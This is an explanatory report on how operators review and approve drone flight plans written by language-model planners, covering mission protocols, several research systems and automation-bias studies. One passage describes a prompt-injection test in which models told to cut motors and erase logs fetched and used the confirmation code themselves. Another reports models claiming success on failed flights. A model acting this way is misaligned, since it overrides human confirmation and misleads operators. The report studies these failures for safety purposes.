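# Operator approval of drone flight plans written by language models

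## What does an operator approve before the drone takes off?

A drone on an automatic flight follows a plan loaded before takeoff. Pilots have long built these plans by clicking points on a map. Since about 2023, researchers have also been connecting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to drone software, so that a person can say or type what the flight is for and get a plan back. In these systems, called language-model planners, the model produces the plan alone or together with conventional planning software. Some planners show the person the plan before takeoff and wait for approval. How many mistakes the person catches depends on what the planner shows and how carefully the person checks it.

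### From request to upload

Suppose an operator types "Fly over the west side of the bridge and take a photo". This example comes from *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025), a study of how developers use language models in software for drones (UAVs, or unmanned aerial vehicles). The model first breaks the sentence into an action, a target location and a type of mission. The result is a short structured record with instructions to fly to specific coordinates and then take a photo. Spoken requests are handled the same way after software converts them to text.

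The sentence gives no altitude, distance from the structure or instruction for the return flight, and the map may show more than one bridge. The planner has to fill each gap from a map service, default settings or the model's guess. In a forest patrol example in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng et al., 2025), the pilot had not said how many aircraft to send, so the system assumed one, and the pilot then asked for five. That system's language model also extracts only the kinds of detail its developers listed in advance, so a remark such as "this is an urgent medicine delivery" has no effect on the route. An operator would find this omission harder to spot than a wrong default, because the resulting plan looks like any other delivery.

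Next, the language model or the planning software behind it writes the mission file, the list of waypoints, altitudes and actions that the drone's autopilot executes. Many open-source drones use MAVLink, which *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes as the standard messaging protocol for sending commands from a ground station to an aircraft and streaming back the aircraft's position, battery level and flight mode. Under MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol*, each item has a command, a place in the sequence and up to seven parameters. For a waypoint, the last three are latitude, longitude and altitude. Other items change the speed or make the drone wait. The bridge flight might need six items: take off, fly to a point west of the bridge, hold, take the photo, fly back, land. Few people could check these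 items in raw form, since the protocol transmits a latitude of 69.69 degrees as 696900000.

The operator sees a preview, which may be text, a map, an altitude profile, a table, code or a simulated flight. It usually appears in a ground control station, the operator's planning and monitoring software. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019), a survey, lists QGroundControl as the most commonly used station and Mission Planner as the second. In QGroundControl's *Plan View*, numbered markers and direction arrows show the route on a map, and a side panel lists every item for editing. A panel along the bottom shows either a terrain-and-altitude chart or figures such as total distance and estimated flight time, so an operator who leaves it on the figures never sees the chart.

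Software has generated waypoints for years. ArduPilot's *Planning a Mission with Waypoints and Events* explains how an operator draws a box around an area and Mission Planner fills it with a back-and-forth pattern for aerial photographs. Because the operator drew the box, they know where the drone should fly. With a language-model planner, the operator has to check a shape they didn't draw, and may have only a one-sentence description of the intended flight to compare it with.

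Altitude needs particular care because the same number can mean three different heights. According to ArduPilot's *Mission Planner Flight PLAN*, an operator can enter altitudes above the launch point (called "home"), above sea level or above the terrain. At a bridge that stands 150 m above sea level, a value of 60 puts the drone 60 m above the launch point under the first setting and 90 m below ground under the second. The two plans look identical on an overhead map. Even with the correct setting, the drone may fly at a different height from the one shown, because QGroundControl estimates the flight from a "planned home" that the operator places on the map, whereas the drone sets its actual home when it arms (readies its motors). If the operator launches from a bank 15 m higher than the planned spot, a mission with altitudes above home will fly 15 m higher than the profile on the screen.

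Some planners bypass the ground station at this stage. The one in *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026) turns the request into lines of code and sends them to a simulated drone once the user confirms. Others offer a plan summary, a shortened description of the mission file in words or pictures. A summary written by the language model can differ from the file, and the autopilot follows only the file. For example, if the summary places the drone west of the bridge but the file has a waypoint to the east, the autopilot will use the eastern waypoint.

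Operators have some reason to distrust a model's account of its own work. In half of Ramos Silva and Burke's failed trials, the operator received a report of success. The researchers attribute part of the failures to misleading status messages from their own software, which the models relied on. Those reports described flights, not plans, so the figure doesn't directly measure how reliable plan summaries are. But a summary from the same model that made the plan is hardly an independent check on it.

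At the confirmation step, the system waits for the operator to accept, edit or reject the plan. This step can have one button or several. In the system that Yuan and colleagues built, the pilot accepts a written flight plan, then a route, then a detailed path, before clicking to upload. The pilot can still move waypoints afterwards in the control software, so the drone may fly a different path from the one the pilot approved.

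During the upload, the ground station sends the number of items in the mission, the drone requests them one by one, and after the last one the drone replies that it has accepted the mission. This acceptance confirms only that the transfer succeeded, not that the plan suits the bridge. The drone also generates an identifier for the stored plan, which the station can use later to check whether the drone still holds the plan that the station sent. MAVLink can't check the plan against the request in the same way, because the request never enters the protocol, so the operator has to compare them.

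The autopilot is the firmware on the drone's flight controller that keeps the aircraft stable and carries out commands. Once it has stored the waypoints, it flies to them in order without further input from the language model.

In twelve of the 22 earlier systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, the model produces a program, a mission file or a structured version of the request once and has no further part in the flight. An operator can still watch and intervene after approving the plan, but by then a mistake can do more than waste time. Some newer drones have no comparable plan to approve. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement, a short burst at a time. The full path is determined only as the drone flies, so an operator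 can approve the instruction and the limits around it, but not a list of waypoints.

### Why an operator might accept a wrong plan

An operator can accept a bad plan because the fault is hard to see. Even a careful reader can miss a wrong altitude reference in one column of a table. Psychologists who study work with machines have focused on a different problem, automation bias, which is relying on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. They distinguish two kinds of error that result from it.

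A commission error is following wrong automated advice despite other information that contradicts it. In the bridge example, the summary describes a photo of the west side, but the map on the same screen shows the waypoint east of the river. The operator relies on the summary and confirms. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, if a power line crosses the route but is missing from the planner's map data, no warning appears. The operator assumes the route is clear, and nobody looks up from the screen to see the pylons.

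Complacency, a related idea, is too little monitoring of automation that usually works. An operator who has approved fifty good plans in a row may look at the fifty-first for only two seconds. Complacency develops after a history of good performance, whereas a commission error can happen on the first day, when an operator studies the map, sees that it contradicts the plan, and approves the plan anyway, assuming the computer knows better. The two overlap in practice, since a person who barely looks will also miss contradicting information, and some researchers have proposed treating them as a single concept.

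If 40% of reviewers in an experiment approve a faulty plan, automation bias or a poor display could be the cause. Telling the two apart requires a comparison group that looks for the same fault without a recommendation from the automation, or that builds the plan by hand.

### Consent and exception

Under what engineers call management by consent, the planner proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects, for instance by launching after a sixty-second countdown that the operator can stop. The two arrangements differ most when the operator is absent. If the operator steps away for ten minutes, the drone stays on the ground under management by consent but takes off under management by exception.

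Under management by consent, the drone takes off only after the operator approves the plan. Under management by exception, it takes off unless the operator objects. The two differ much less when the operator is present but not paying attention, since pressing "confirm" by habit adds only a click. Consent guarantees that somebody acted before takeoff, but not that they compared the plan with anything.

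Consent also doesn't suit every decision. The server that Ramos Silva and Burke built sends the drone home when the battery falls to 25% and lands it at 10%, without anyone's approval, because a drone that waits for an answer may fall. A delay before takeoff usually does little harm, which is the main argument for requiring consent there.

### Approval as a detection task

Leaving aside how the operator reaches a decision, the confirmation step works like an inspection line. Some plans are faulty and some are sound, and the reviewer sorts them. Let p be the share of faulty plans among all plans that reach the reviewer, and let d be the detection rate, the share of those faulty plans that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The reviewer misses the remaining share, 1 − d. The share of all plans that fly with a fault is then

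p(1 − d).

The false-rejection rate is the share of sound plans that the reviewer turns down. A hypothetical example is a set of 100 plans with p = 10%, d = 60% and a false-rejection rate of 10%.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Sound plans | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Of 100 plans, 10 are faulty, and the reviewer misses 40% of those, so four faulty plans are flown. The reviewer rejects 15 plans, nine of which are sound, so most rejections are wrong even though the reviewer catches most of the faults. Four of the 85 approved plans are faulty, so the review cuts the share of faulty plans from 10% to just under 5%.

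The detection rate means little without the false-rejection rate. A reviewer who rejects every plan detects 100% of the faulty ones but also rejects every sound one. A reviewer who rejects one plan in ten at random detects about 10% of the faulty ones. An experiment that includes only faulty plans therefore cannot show whether a reviewer can recognize faults or just rejects plans often.

A single value of d also does not show which faults get through. Suppose that five of the ten faulty plans have a misplaced waypoint and five have the wrong altitude reference. A reviewer who uses only the map might catch all five misplaced waypoints and one of the altitude faults. Then d is again 60%, but the four faulty plans that fly would all have the wrong altitude reference, which may well be the more dangerous fault.

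If p falls to 1% and the other two rates stay the same, ten of every 1,000 plans are faulty, and the reviewer catches six and lets four fly. The reviewer also rejects 99 of the 990 sound plans, so 94% of all rejections are now mistakes. That gives the reviewer good reason to stop rejecting plans, and perhaps to stop checking them. If d then drops to 20%, eight faulty plans in 1,000 fly. This is still far better than the 40 in 1,000 of the first example, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the planner, and the reviewer catches only two faulty plans per 1,000. The formula treats p and d as independent, but d may change as an operator learns how reliable the planner is. The formula also covers only one round of review, and a rejected plan normally comes back in a new version that may have its own fault.

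Developers can estimate p by running a planner on many requests and checking the results. The detection rate, d, is harder to estimate, because when a faulty plan flies without an accident, there is usually no record that anyone missed the fault. Researchers therefore put faults into plans on purpose, called seeded errors, and count how many of them reviewers find. Few have done this with drone operators and language-model plans, so most of the available numbers come from pilots, operators of earlier drone planners and users of other language-model tools. Those numbers are needed to estimate d when a person reviews a plausible plan made by someone else's software, and to identify what raises or lowers it.

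## How are confirm-before-takeoff systems built?

Systems that wait for an operator's approval differ in what they display, whether the display comes from the mission file or the language model, and what the operator can edit. They also differ in whether the drone flies the approved file and whether changes made during flight need a new approval. Several published language-model planners have no approval step. Some depend on software that blocks dangerous commands, others on a pilot with a radio transmitter, and one asks the operator questions while the plan is still incomplete.

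### Three acceptances before upload

NeLV (Next-Generation LLM for UAV), which Yuan and colleagues built at Purdue University, has the most explicit approval sequence of these designs. It plans flights for the Windracers ULTRA, a cargo drone that weighs up to 510 kg at takeoff. In 2025 the researchers judged general-purpose language models too weak to plan such flights, so NeLV's model only extracts details from the pilot's request, such as the departure point, the destination and the kinds of place to visit. Conventional algorithms then plan the flight.

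In one demonstration, the pilot asked for a flight from Indianapolis to Purdue with a stop at a pharmacy, then added a supermarket. The approval has four steps:

1. The model replies in a chat window with a text plan that gives the two airports and the kinds of stop.
2. The pilot clicks "Plan Route". An algorithm chooses the actual shops, weighing customer ratings and numbers of reviews against distance, and the window shows the route.
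3. The pilot clicks "Plan Path". Another algorithm adds waypoints between the stops, and the window shows the detailed path.
4. The pilot clicks "Upload Path", which sends the path to Windracers Mission Control, the ground control station for this aircraft.

Each click accepts what is on the screen and starts the next stage. The researchers describe no separate button for accepting, so a pilot who only wants to see the route clicks the same button as one who has read the text plan and agrees with it, and the record of clicks is the same in both cases.

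The model writes only the text plan, and planning algorithms produce the route and path, so the model can't misdescribe them. The text plan doesn't specify which shops the drone will visit. The Yelp data the researchers used list 54 pharmacies and 234 supermarkets in Indianapolis, so "a pharmacy and a supermarket" could mean any of 12,636 pairs, and the pilot learns which pair the algorithm chose only when the route appears. The data also have no live updates, so a pharmacy that closed last year would look like any other stop on the map.

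The map of the detailed path shows controlled airspace as blue circles and weather risk as a colored overlay. But for this flight the researchers set the planner to favor a short path over avoiding weather and restricted airspace. The planner could therefore follow its settings and still send the drone through a blue circle, and the pilot would have to notice and object.

Some faults, such as a wrong cruise altitude, don't show on a map because the route looks the same at any altitude. For a flight from New York to Los Angeles, the window offered several routes with refueling stops and the pilot chose the cheapest. The researchers assumed a cruise altitude of about 30,000 feet (9,100 m), although they give the ULTRA's maximum as 4,000 m. Their airspace check ran from 15,000 feet (about 4,600 m) to 40,000 feet, so it covered no altitude within that maximum.

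The fuel figures have a similar problem. The planner allows legs of up to 876 km, the range on a full 80-litre tank, but the researchers also budget about ten litres for each takeoff and landing. An 850 km leg would therefore be allowed but need almost 88 litres, more than the tank holds, unless the planner subtracts the ten litres in a step the paper doesn't mention. A pilot could catch this only with the fuel figures and a reason to do the sum.

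Yuan and colleagues report demonstrations of a forest patrol, the delivery and the cross-country flight. They did not seed errors, count how many the pilot caught or compare three acceptances with one, so NeLV provides no estimate of how often the acceptance steps catch errors. Three acceptances may also give the pilot fewer than three chances to catch a fault, since one that appears only in the detailed path cannot be found in the text plan or the route.

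### A mission file in an ordinary ground station

A planner can use existing ground-control software as its approval screen. Ramos Silva and Burke mention an earlier system whose model turns an instruction into a plan file for QGroundControl. An operator who opens the file sees the same map, item list and altitude chart as for a plan made by hand.

Reviewing the plan in a ground control station has two advantages over reading a summary in a chat window. The station draws its display from the mission items, so if the model puts a waypoint on the wrong side of a river, the operator sees the marker on the wrong side. The operator can also edit any item before uploading the plan, without describing the correction to the model and risking changes to other items.

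The drawback is that the operator needs to know how to read a ground station, and much of the appeal of a language-model planner is that people don't need that skill. The operator also has to remember the request or keep it open in another window.

### Software checks in place of a person

Other designs have no approval screen and put software between the model and the aircraft. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a planner for drones that run PX4, an open-source autopilot. A single call to the language model produces brief reasoning and an ordered list of commands from a fixed set. For "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", the list is takeoff(5) and forward(3).

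PEACE has no step at which a person checks that list, although almost anyone could. Its executor sends the commands to the aircraft one after another. A separate service first checks whether each movement stays within an altitude band and a horizontal boundary around the takeoff point. These checks are purely geometric, so nothing the model writes in its reasoning can affect whether a command passes. The plan and the reasoning go into a log that people can read after the flight.

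The service can't check whether the drone is going to the right place. If both sides of the bridge lie within the boundary, a flight to either side passes. Uysal and colleagues tested 108 prompts in simulation, including eight written to break the safety limits. They describe which kinds of task went well and which failed, but give no success rates.

The drone server that Ramos Silva and Burke built has many more checks. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which software offers tools to a language model. The model can call 98 tools, and the server checks each call for permission, altitude, speed, position and the state of the aircraft before anything reaches the autopilot. It also checks whole missions against a geofence, a boundary that the drone must not cross, before uploading them. In 110 simulated attempts to send a drone outside the geofence, no drone crossed it.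 The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds per call, so they add little delay.

When the server receives a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors, it replies with a plain-language statement of the consequences and a one-time code. The drone acts only if the same command is sent again with the code. But the reply goes to the software that sent the command, so the language model can read the code and confirm the command without involving a person.

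Ramos Silva and Burke tested this with a prompt that falsely claimed authority and told the model to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 m and erase the flight logs. The altitude limit stopped the climb, and the server rejected every invented code. Some models then requested a real code, returned it and cut the simulated drone's motors. Across the trials, injected instructions of this kind led to a destructive command in 13 cases. The researchers conclude that a code sent through the model's own channel stops accidents and forgeries but not a model that persists, and they leave a second step outside that channel to future work. They wrote the server's adversarial test suite themselves, so its score of 29 out of 29 covers only the attacks they thought of.

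On real flights, a safety pilot held a radio transmitter that could override the software or cut the motors. This let the pilot control the aircraft, but it wasn't a way to approve a plan, and some tests had no complete plan to approve. In one, the model had to roll an imaginary die, fly one meter in the direction it gave and land, so the drone had no destination when the operator sent the request. In another, in simulation, the model looked up the nearest hospital through a map service and flew there. If the server rejected the location as out of range, the model was prompted to find a closer one, so an operator who approved the request would have approved whichever hospital the model ended up with. The drone completed that mission in 37 of 51 trials.

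Software limits and human review catch different faults, so there is a case for using both. A geofence catches a waypoint 50 km away every time, even on the fiftieth flight of the day. It won't catch a plan that goes to the wrong bridge 200 m away, but a person who knows the site might. However, once software has removed the gross errors, the reviewer sees fewer faulty plans, and the remaining faults look reasonable on a map.

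### Questions instead of a preview

In *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) involve the operator earlier. Their software asks the operator yes-or-no questions before it computes the path. It asks when it can't determine the nature of an obstacle, such as smoke that may or may not be safe to cross, and when a request fits several objects, such as "the box" in a room with four boxes.

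For an obstacle, the planner works out one path for each of the two possible answers. If the paths have nearly the same cost and stay close together, it skips the question, because the answer would hardly change the flight. The developers set the thresholds for both cost and distance.

The rule saves the operator's time, but cost and distance don't measure danger. Suppose the path through the smoke is 40 m long and the path around it is 43 m. With generous thresholds, the drone follows its current path without asking the operator. If the smoke is toxic or hides a cable, it would have been worth asking the operator about the 3 m detour. Fang and colleagues don't say which path the drone would be following in such a case.

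When it does ask, the software picks the question that is expected to remove the most uncertainty:

information gain = H(before) − expected H(after the answer),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely boxes give H = 2 bits. If one box is red, the question "Are you referring to the red box?" gets a yes a quarter of the time, which settles the matter, and a no three quarters of the time, which leaves three boxes and 1.58 bits. The expected remainder is 1.19 bits and the gain is 0.81. If two of the boxes are large, asking whether the operator means a large one always leaves two boxes, for a gain of 1 bit. The software would ask about size first.

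In a simulated warehouse fire, the drone succeeded in 100% of runs with this method and in 77% without any questions. Asking about every uncertainty also gave 100%, but took 2.0 questions per run instead of 1.4. When a real drone had to fetch medicine from one of several boxes, the success rate rose from 35% to 100% over 20 trials. With only 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The comparison planner could not learn which box the operator meant, so the gap mostly shows that the request lacked a necessary detail. The researchers don't report any wrong answers from operators, and a wrong answer would go straight into the drone's map as fact.

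In the real trials, the drone asked its question during the mission, after its cameras had found several boxes. Fang and colleagues describe no point at which the operator sees and approves the finished path. The operator confirms only the facts that the software selects. In the bridge example, this would probably settle which bridge the operator means. It would not reveal a wrong altitude reference, because the software would not treat the altitude as uncertain and so would not ask about it.

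### Does the approved plan fly?

In NeLV, the last thing the pilot accepts in the chat window is the path, but the aircraft flies a longer version called the trajectory. Software replaces the first and last points with takeoff and landing circuits around the runway, and adds loops where the drone is to drop or collect cargo. The takeoff circuit lets the drone wait for clearance from air traffic control, and the researchers placed one of its waypoints to keep the drone from flying over the active runway. The pilot can inspect the trajectory in Mission Control before takeoff, but the researchers describe no further acceptance step for it.

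PEACE can change a plan as it runs. If the model requests an altitude outside the permitted band, the safety service substitutes the nearest permitted value and the flight continues. This can cause a crash. If the limit is 30 m and the plan is to climb to 50 m and then fly forward over 40 m trees, the service lowers the climb to 30 m but leaves the forward movement unchanged, and the drone flies into the trees. If the model requests a position outside the boundary, the service aborts the command and the planner tries again. A system with a confirmation step that altered altitudes this way would have to do so before drawing the preview, or the operator would approve a height that the drone never reaches.

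A system can keep the approved plan and the flown plan the same by using one program for both simulation and flight. In *AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026), a language model writes a mission program that can be run first in a simulator. Software compares the simulated flight with a known correct one, and the unchanged program can then run on the real drone. With the strongest models tested, all 25 runs of five inspection, delivery and search missions succeeded at the first attempt.

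This check needs a correct flight to compare against, which exists for a benchmark but rarely for a new request. An operator could instead watch and approve the simulation, but the same program can still produce a different flight. In one of the missions, the drone searches an area for a person in a hazard vest and follows them once the camera detects them. The operator can approve the search area and the rule for following, but the drone's path after detection depends on where the person goes.

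The same request can also produce a different plan on another day. Mariano's system for a small indoor drone, described in *Toward Context-aware LLM-driven UAVs*, stores users' feedback after each flight and reuses routines that the model wrote earlier. Users can also describe in words where the drone may fly. In a study with ten participants, those who used this system rated the effect of their feedback as more useful than those who used one without the memory. Because memory can change the plan, an operator can't rely on having approved the same request last week.

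### Changes after takeoff

Approval before takeoff is less useful if the plan can later change without review. In Mission Control, a NeLV pilot can delete a waypoint during the flight, and the drone then heads for the next one. The pilot can also drag waypoints on the map or type new coordinates and altitudes. These edits do not go back through the three acceptances. If a deleted waypoint was there to take the drone around restricted airspace, the direct path to the next one may cross that airspace.

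*Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, by Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, describes a test of a system in which a language model changes an existing flight plan. Someone makes the plan in QGroundControl and uploads it before the flight, and the model then divides the waypoints among three drones. An operator can later type "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue", and the model converts this into commands for both aircraft. If it transferred only waypoints 25 and 26, blue's route would look normal, but no drone would survey 27 and 28. The operator's map shows planned and completed routes, and a separate view shows the exact prompts and model outputs. Both could reveal the error, but the paper describes no pause for the operator to review the new division before the drones act on it.

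Ludwig and colleagues tried their system in four live flights, each with a safety pilot for every drone. In the fourth, the operator made an unplanned request and the drones carried it out. In the second and third, the model declined to take over from the safety pilots and reported unmet safety conditions, but the operator kept repeating the command. Ludwig and colleagues took this as a sign that the system needs clearer confirmation mechanisms and a fallback control method.

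In one military product, the operator also gives approval during flight. BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025) describes a controller that turns spoken or typed instructions into commands, which the drone carries out on its own. If the drone detects a possible threat, the software suggests an action, and the operator can confirm it, ask for more detail or assign a different task. The company says this keeps humans in the loop throughout, but its account includes no preview of the first plan, so the operator does not approve a route before takeoff. The page is promotional and gives no results on how well operators judge the suggestions.

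When a command fails in PEACE, the model automatically gets a new description of the surroundings and writes a new plan, which the executor carries out. If developers added an approval screen at the start, it would cover only the first plan. On long missions with Ramos Silva and Burke's server, by contrast, the autopilot stores the waypoints and the model can only monitor, pause, resume or abort the flight. Apart from fixed safety responses such as returning home on a low battery, the drone flies the plan it received. That makes approval more meaningful, but the drone can't route around a storm that appears after takeoff.

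When a planner asks for a new approval in flight, the battery drains while the operator reads. The same server has a rule that could serve as a compromise. When the server loses reliable data about the aircraft's state, it still allows commands that bring the drone down, home or to a stop, but blocks commands that start new movement. A planner could treat changes to an approved plan the same way, with landing or returning home available at once and any new waypoint waiting for the operator. Ramos Silva and Burke use the rule only for lost data, so it is untested for approvals.

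The table compares the designs on the same points. "None described" means that the developers' account includes no such feature.

| Design | Display before takeoff and its source | What a person can edit | Does the approved plan fly? | Change in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeLV (Yuan and colleagues) | Text plan from the model, then route and path from algorithms | Request by chat; waypoints in Mission Control | Not exactly: software adds circuits and loops | Pilot edits directly, with no repeat of the acceptances |
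| Model-written file in QGroundControl | Map, item list and altitude chart from the mission file | Every item | Yes, if nobody changes it after upload | Operator edits and uploads again |
| PEACE (Uysal and colleagues) | None described; the log is for later review | None described | No approval; software may alter altitudes | Automatic replanning after a failure |
| Model Context Protocol server (Ramos Silva and Burke) | Chat replies from the model, if a person is present | Request by chat | No approval of a plan; software blocks calls that break its rules | Long missions stay fixed, apart from safety responses |
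| Active elicitation (Fang and colleagues) | Yes-or-no questions worded by the model | Answers to the questions | No approval of the path | New questions when the drone meets a gap that matters |
| AeroGen (Astu and Simmhan) | Optional simulated flight of the generated program | None described | Same program, but its path can depend on what the camera detects | The program's own rules decide |
| Three-drone system (Ludwig and colleagues) | QGroundControl plan made by a person | Every item before upload | Model divides the plan among the drones | Operator asks by chat; no review of the result described |
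| BAE Systems controller | None described | Instruction, by voice or text | No approval of a first plan described | Operator confirms, questions or replaces suggested actions |

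## What have studies of drone operators measured?

None of the developers in the table above counted how many faulty plans their operators caught. The closest published measurement comes from a simulated search-and-rescue mission that drones flew with and without an operator's approval of the language model's plan. Older experiments with conventional planners show when operators check a suggested route and when they accept a faulty one, though most report times or average scores instead of detection rates.

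### Missions with and without confirmation

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-CRF, a planner for three drones at a disaster site. The operator explains the task by voice or marking up an image. A language model turns the request into a structured record, divides the work among the drones and writes a Python script that flies all three.

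The operator then gets three views of the plan: a short plain-language summary, the model's step-by-step reasoning, which opens on request, and the Python code itself. The drone doesn't fly until the operator confirms. If the operator rejects the plan and gives a reason, the model's next version must account for it. All three views come from the model, and the researchers describe no map or altitude chart drawn from the code, so an operator who wants to check the summary has to read the Python.

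In the test mission, one drone mapped obstacles from 50 to 100 m up, one searched for survivors at 10 to 30 m with an infrared camera, and one relayed radio signals. The mission failed at once if a drone hit an obstacle, flew into a wind zone or lost its link. To keep the link, the relay drone had to stay within 400 m of each of the other two and within 1,000 m of the base station.

A plan that breaks the link rule can look reasonable. The disaster zone had a radius of 500 m, and a summary might read "the relay drone hovers over the center of the zone". The link would then break whenever another drone entered the outermost 100 m, which make up 36% of the zone's area. A reviewer would have to know the zone's radius and the link's range, and compare them, to notice the problem.

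Ji and colleagues recruited ten drone operators (three experts, four intermediates and three novices). Each attempted ten randomly generated scenes with each of four methods, for 400 trials in all. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, effort, frustration and similar factors. Higher scores mean more work.

| Method | Missions that succeeded | Survivors found | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
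|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code by hand | 87% | 93.1% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
| Model without LLM-CRF's knowledge base and worked examples | 11% | 68.5% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| LLM-CRF, first plan flown without confirmation | 62% | 79.8% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| LLM-CRF with confirmation and feedback | 94% | 94.8% | 463 s | 28.3 |

Confirmation and feedback reduced failures from 38% to 6%, a cut of 84%. This is not a detection rate, because half of the original failures did not come from faults that a reviewer could see. Ji and colleagues attribute 19 of the 38 points to wind zones, 12 to a badly placed relay drone and 7 to path-finding errors among obstacles. The simulator creates wind zones at random places more than 60 seconds into the mission, after the operator has reviewed the plan. Even a perfect check of the preview could have prevented only the relay and path failures, which account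 for 19 points. The success rate rose by 32 points, so at least 13 of them must have come from something else.

Operators probably contributed information that the planner lacked, as in the researchers' example of an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the planner to avoid the northwest quadrant. Contributing information is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it is a different skill from finding a mistake in a plan. It's also unclear how operators steered the drones around wind that hadn't appeared yet, because every method had to produce one complete script. They may have replanned during the flight, or the 60-second clock may have run while they were reading. In the second case, some wind zones already existed when they approved the plan, and the 13-point figure would be too high. Ji and colleagues don't describe the timing in enough detail to settle this.

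The same subtraction gives a rough range for the faults in the plans. Wind can explain at most 19 of the 32 points, so at least 13 came from relay and path faults. The confirmation step therefore removed between 13 and 19 of the 19, or 68% to 100%. This is the nearest thing to a detection rate for drone operators reviewing language-model plans, but it's weak. It assumes that the model made the same mistakes equally often in both conditions. It also counts accidental repairs as detections. For example, a new plan written because of a weather alert might fix a relay fault that nobody had noticed.

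Ji and colleagues also report that replanning succeeded in 97% of the cases that operators flagged. This figure measures how well the model used corrections. If operators had flagged 33 plans and the model had repaired 32, the figure would be 97% whether the operators had missed two other faults or twenty. Finding d in the formula p(1 − d) requires a count of the faulty plans that operators approved. The researchers don't report that count or the number of sound plans that operators rejected.

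Ji and colleagues claim that passing the confirmed code straight to the drones completely mitigates "the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution". This is right in the narrow sense that the model can't add a new mistake after the operator has approved the script, but the drones can still carry out a mistake already in it. Six of the 100 confirmed missions failed, and they don't give the causes, so the model's plan could have caused anywhere from none to all of those failures.

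The study's table and discussion contradict each other on workload. The table gives a score of 42.8 without confirmation and 28.3 with it, which would mean that confirmation made the task easier. In the discussion, the researchers write that confirmation raised the score from 28.3 to 42.8. Their conclusion also gives 28.3 for the full system, so the table is probably what they intended. A lower score with confirmation is possible, because the questionnaire covers frustration and how well people think they performed, and missions fail more often without confirmation. Still, the study can't be used to show that approving plans takes operators little effort. The advertised workload reduction of 42.9% is also wrong, because the score fell by 42.9 points, from 71.2 to 28.3, which is a 60% reduction.

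Missions with confirmation took 76 seconds longer on average than those without, but this difference doesn't measure reading time. Timing stopped when a mission failed, and many missions without confirmation failed, which may have lowered their average time.

The comparison with people working alone has three weaknesses. The operators working alone wrote and debugged Python, whereas most drone pilots would plan the flight on a map. The full system's lead over them was seven missions in 100, which could be due to chance. Each operator also flew the same ten scenes with all four methods, and Ji and colleagues don't report the order, so some operators may have already known where the obstacles were when they reviewed LLM-CRF's plans.

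### Do operators check a suggested route?

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews a series of experiments by the US Air Force's research laboratory in which one person supervised several simulated drones. Software helped assign new tasks to the drones and then reroute them to carry out those tasks. The researchers could vary how much of each job the software did.

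In the first experiment, participants rerouted either one drone or three, at three levels of automation. They took longer when the automation was high, because the software sometimes made mistakes and they spent time verifying its suggestions. A confirmation step has the same problem. If planning a route by hand takes 60 seconds and checking a finished one takes 70, the software makes the operator slower, and people under time pressure then have a reason to skip the check.

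A later experiment, with more frequent and more difficult tasks, found the opposite. Participants with more automation seemed to become complacent, and missed a routing error that came after a run of reliable trials. When the router was less reliable, participants did better with less automation. Ruff and Calhoun's explanation is that people who do more of the task themselves depend less on whether the software is right.

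These two results are compatible, since complacency takes time to develop. An hour-long study of a language-model planner might end before complacency sets in. But the review doesn't give the router's reliability in either experiment, or the share of participants who missed the error, so it doesn't provide a value for d.

The researchers then changed the routing task so that participants had to inspect the route on a map and judge whether it was suitable, rather than only confirm its parameters. This is close to what a drone operator does with a preview. The review reports only that the level of automation on one job affected performance on another, not whether inspecting the map helped people find more bad routes.

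In two of the experiments, people performed better when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was mostly manual and the other mostly automatic. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that people in the mixed arrangement lost track of what the software was doing. A flight planner could cause similar confusion if it waits for approval of the route but sets the altitude and camera angle without approval. After a few flights, the operator may come to think that approving the route covers all three.

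In another experiment, participants chose their own level of automation for a different job, analyzing images. The most extraverted people tended to choose management by exception, and less extraverted people chose management by consent. The correlation was very strong, but the pattern might be different for routes. If it is similar, operators who can decide whether a drone planner waits for them might choose based more on their temperament than on how dangerous the flight is.

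The laboratory also tested software that raised the level of automation when a participant's performance fell and lowered it when performance recovered. Participants did better at image analysis and some other tasks than with a fixed level. However, high automation improved the scores, so participants rarely did badly enough to trigger a reduction and tended to stay at the level where complacency is most likely. The researchers corrected this by making reductions easier to trigger. A planner that removed approval steps whenever its missions went well could also drift toward high automation, because good results can come from a good planner and don't show how well the operator is performing.

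In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart tested three rates at which software proposed new schedules to an operator supervising a network of unmanned vehicles. Rapid replanning raised workload and worsened performance. A language-model planner can write a new plan every time the weather or the battery estimate changes, so it could easily produce more plans than one person can properly approve.

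### When the operator knows something the software doesn't

Among these studies, the clearest test of whether people accept a wrong recommendation involved the US Navy's Tomahawk missile. The Navy was developing a version that operators could redirect in flight, and it needed to know how much the software should help them choose a missile for a new target. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested this with 64 engineering students.

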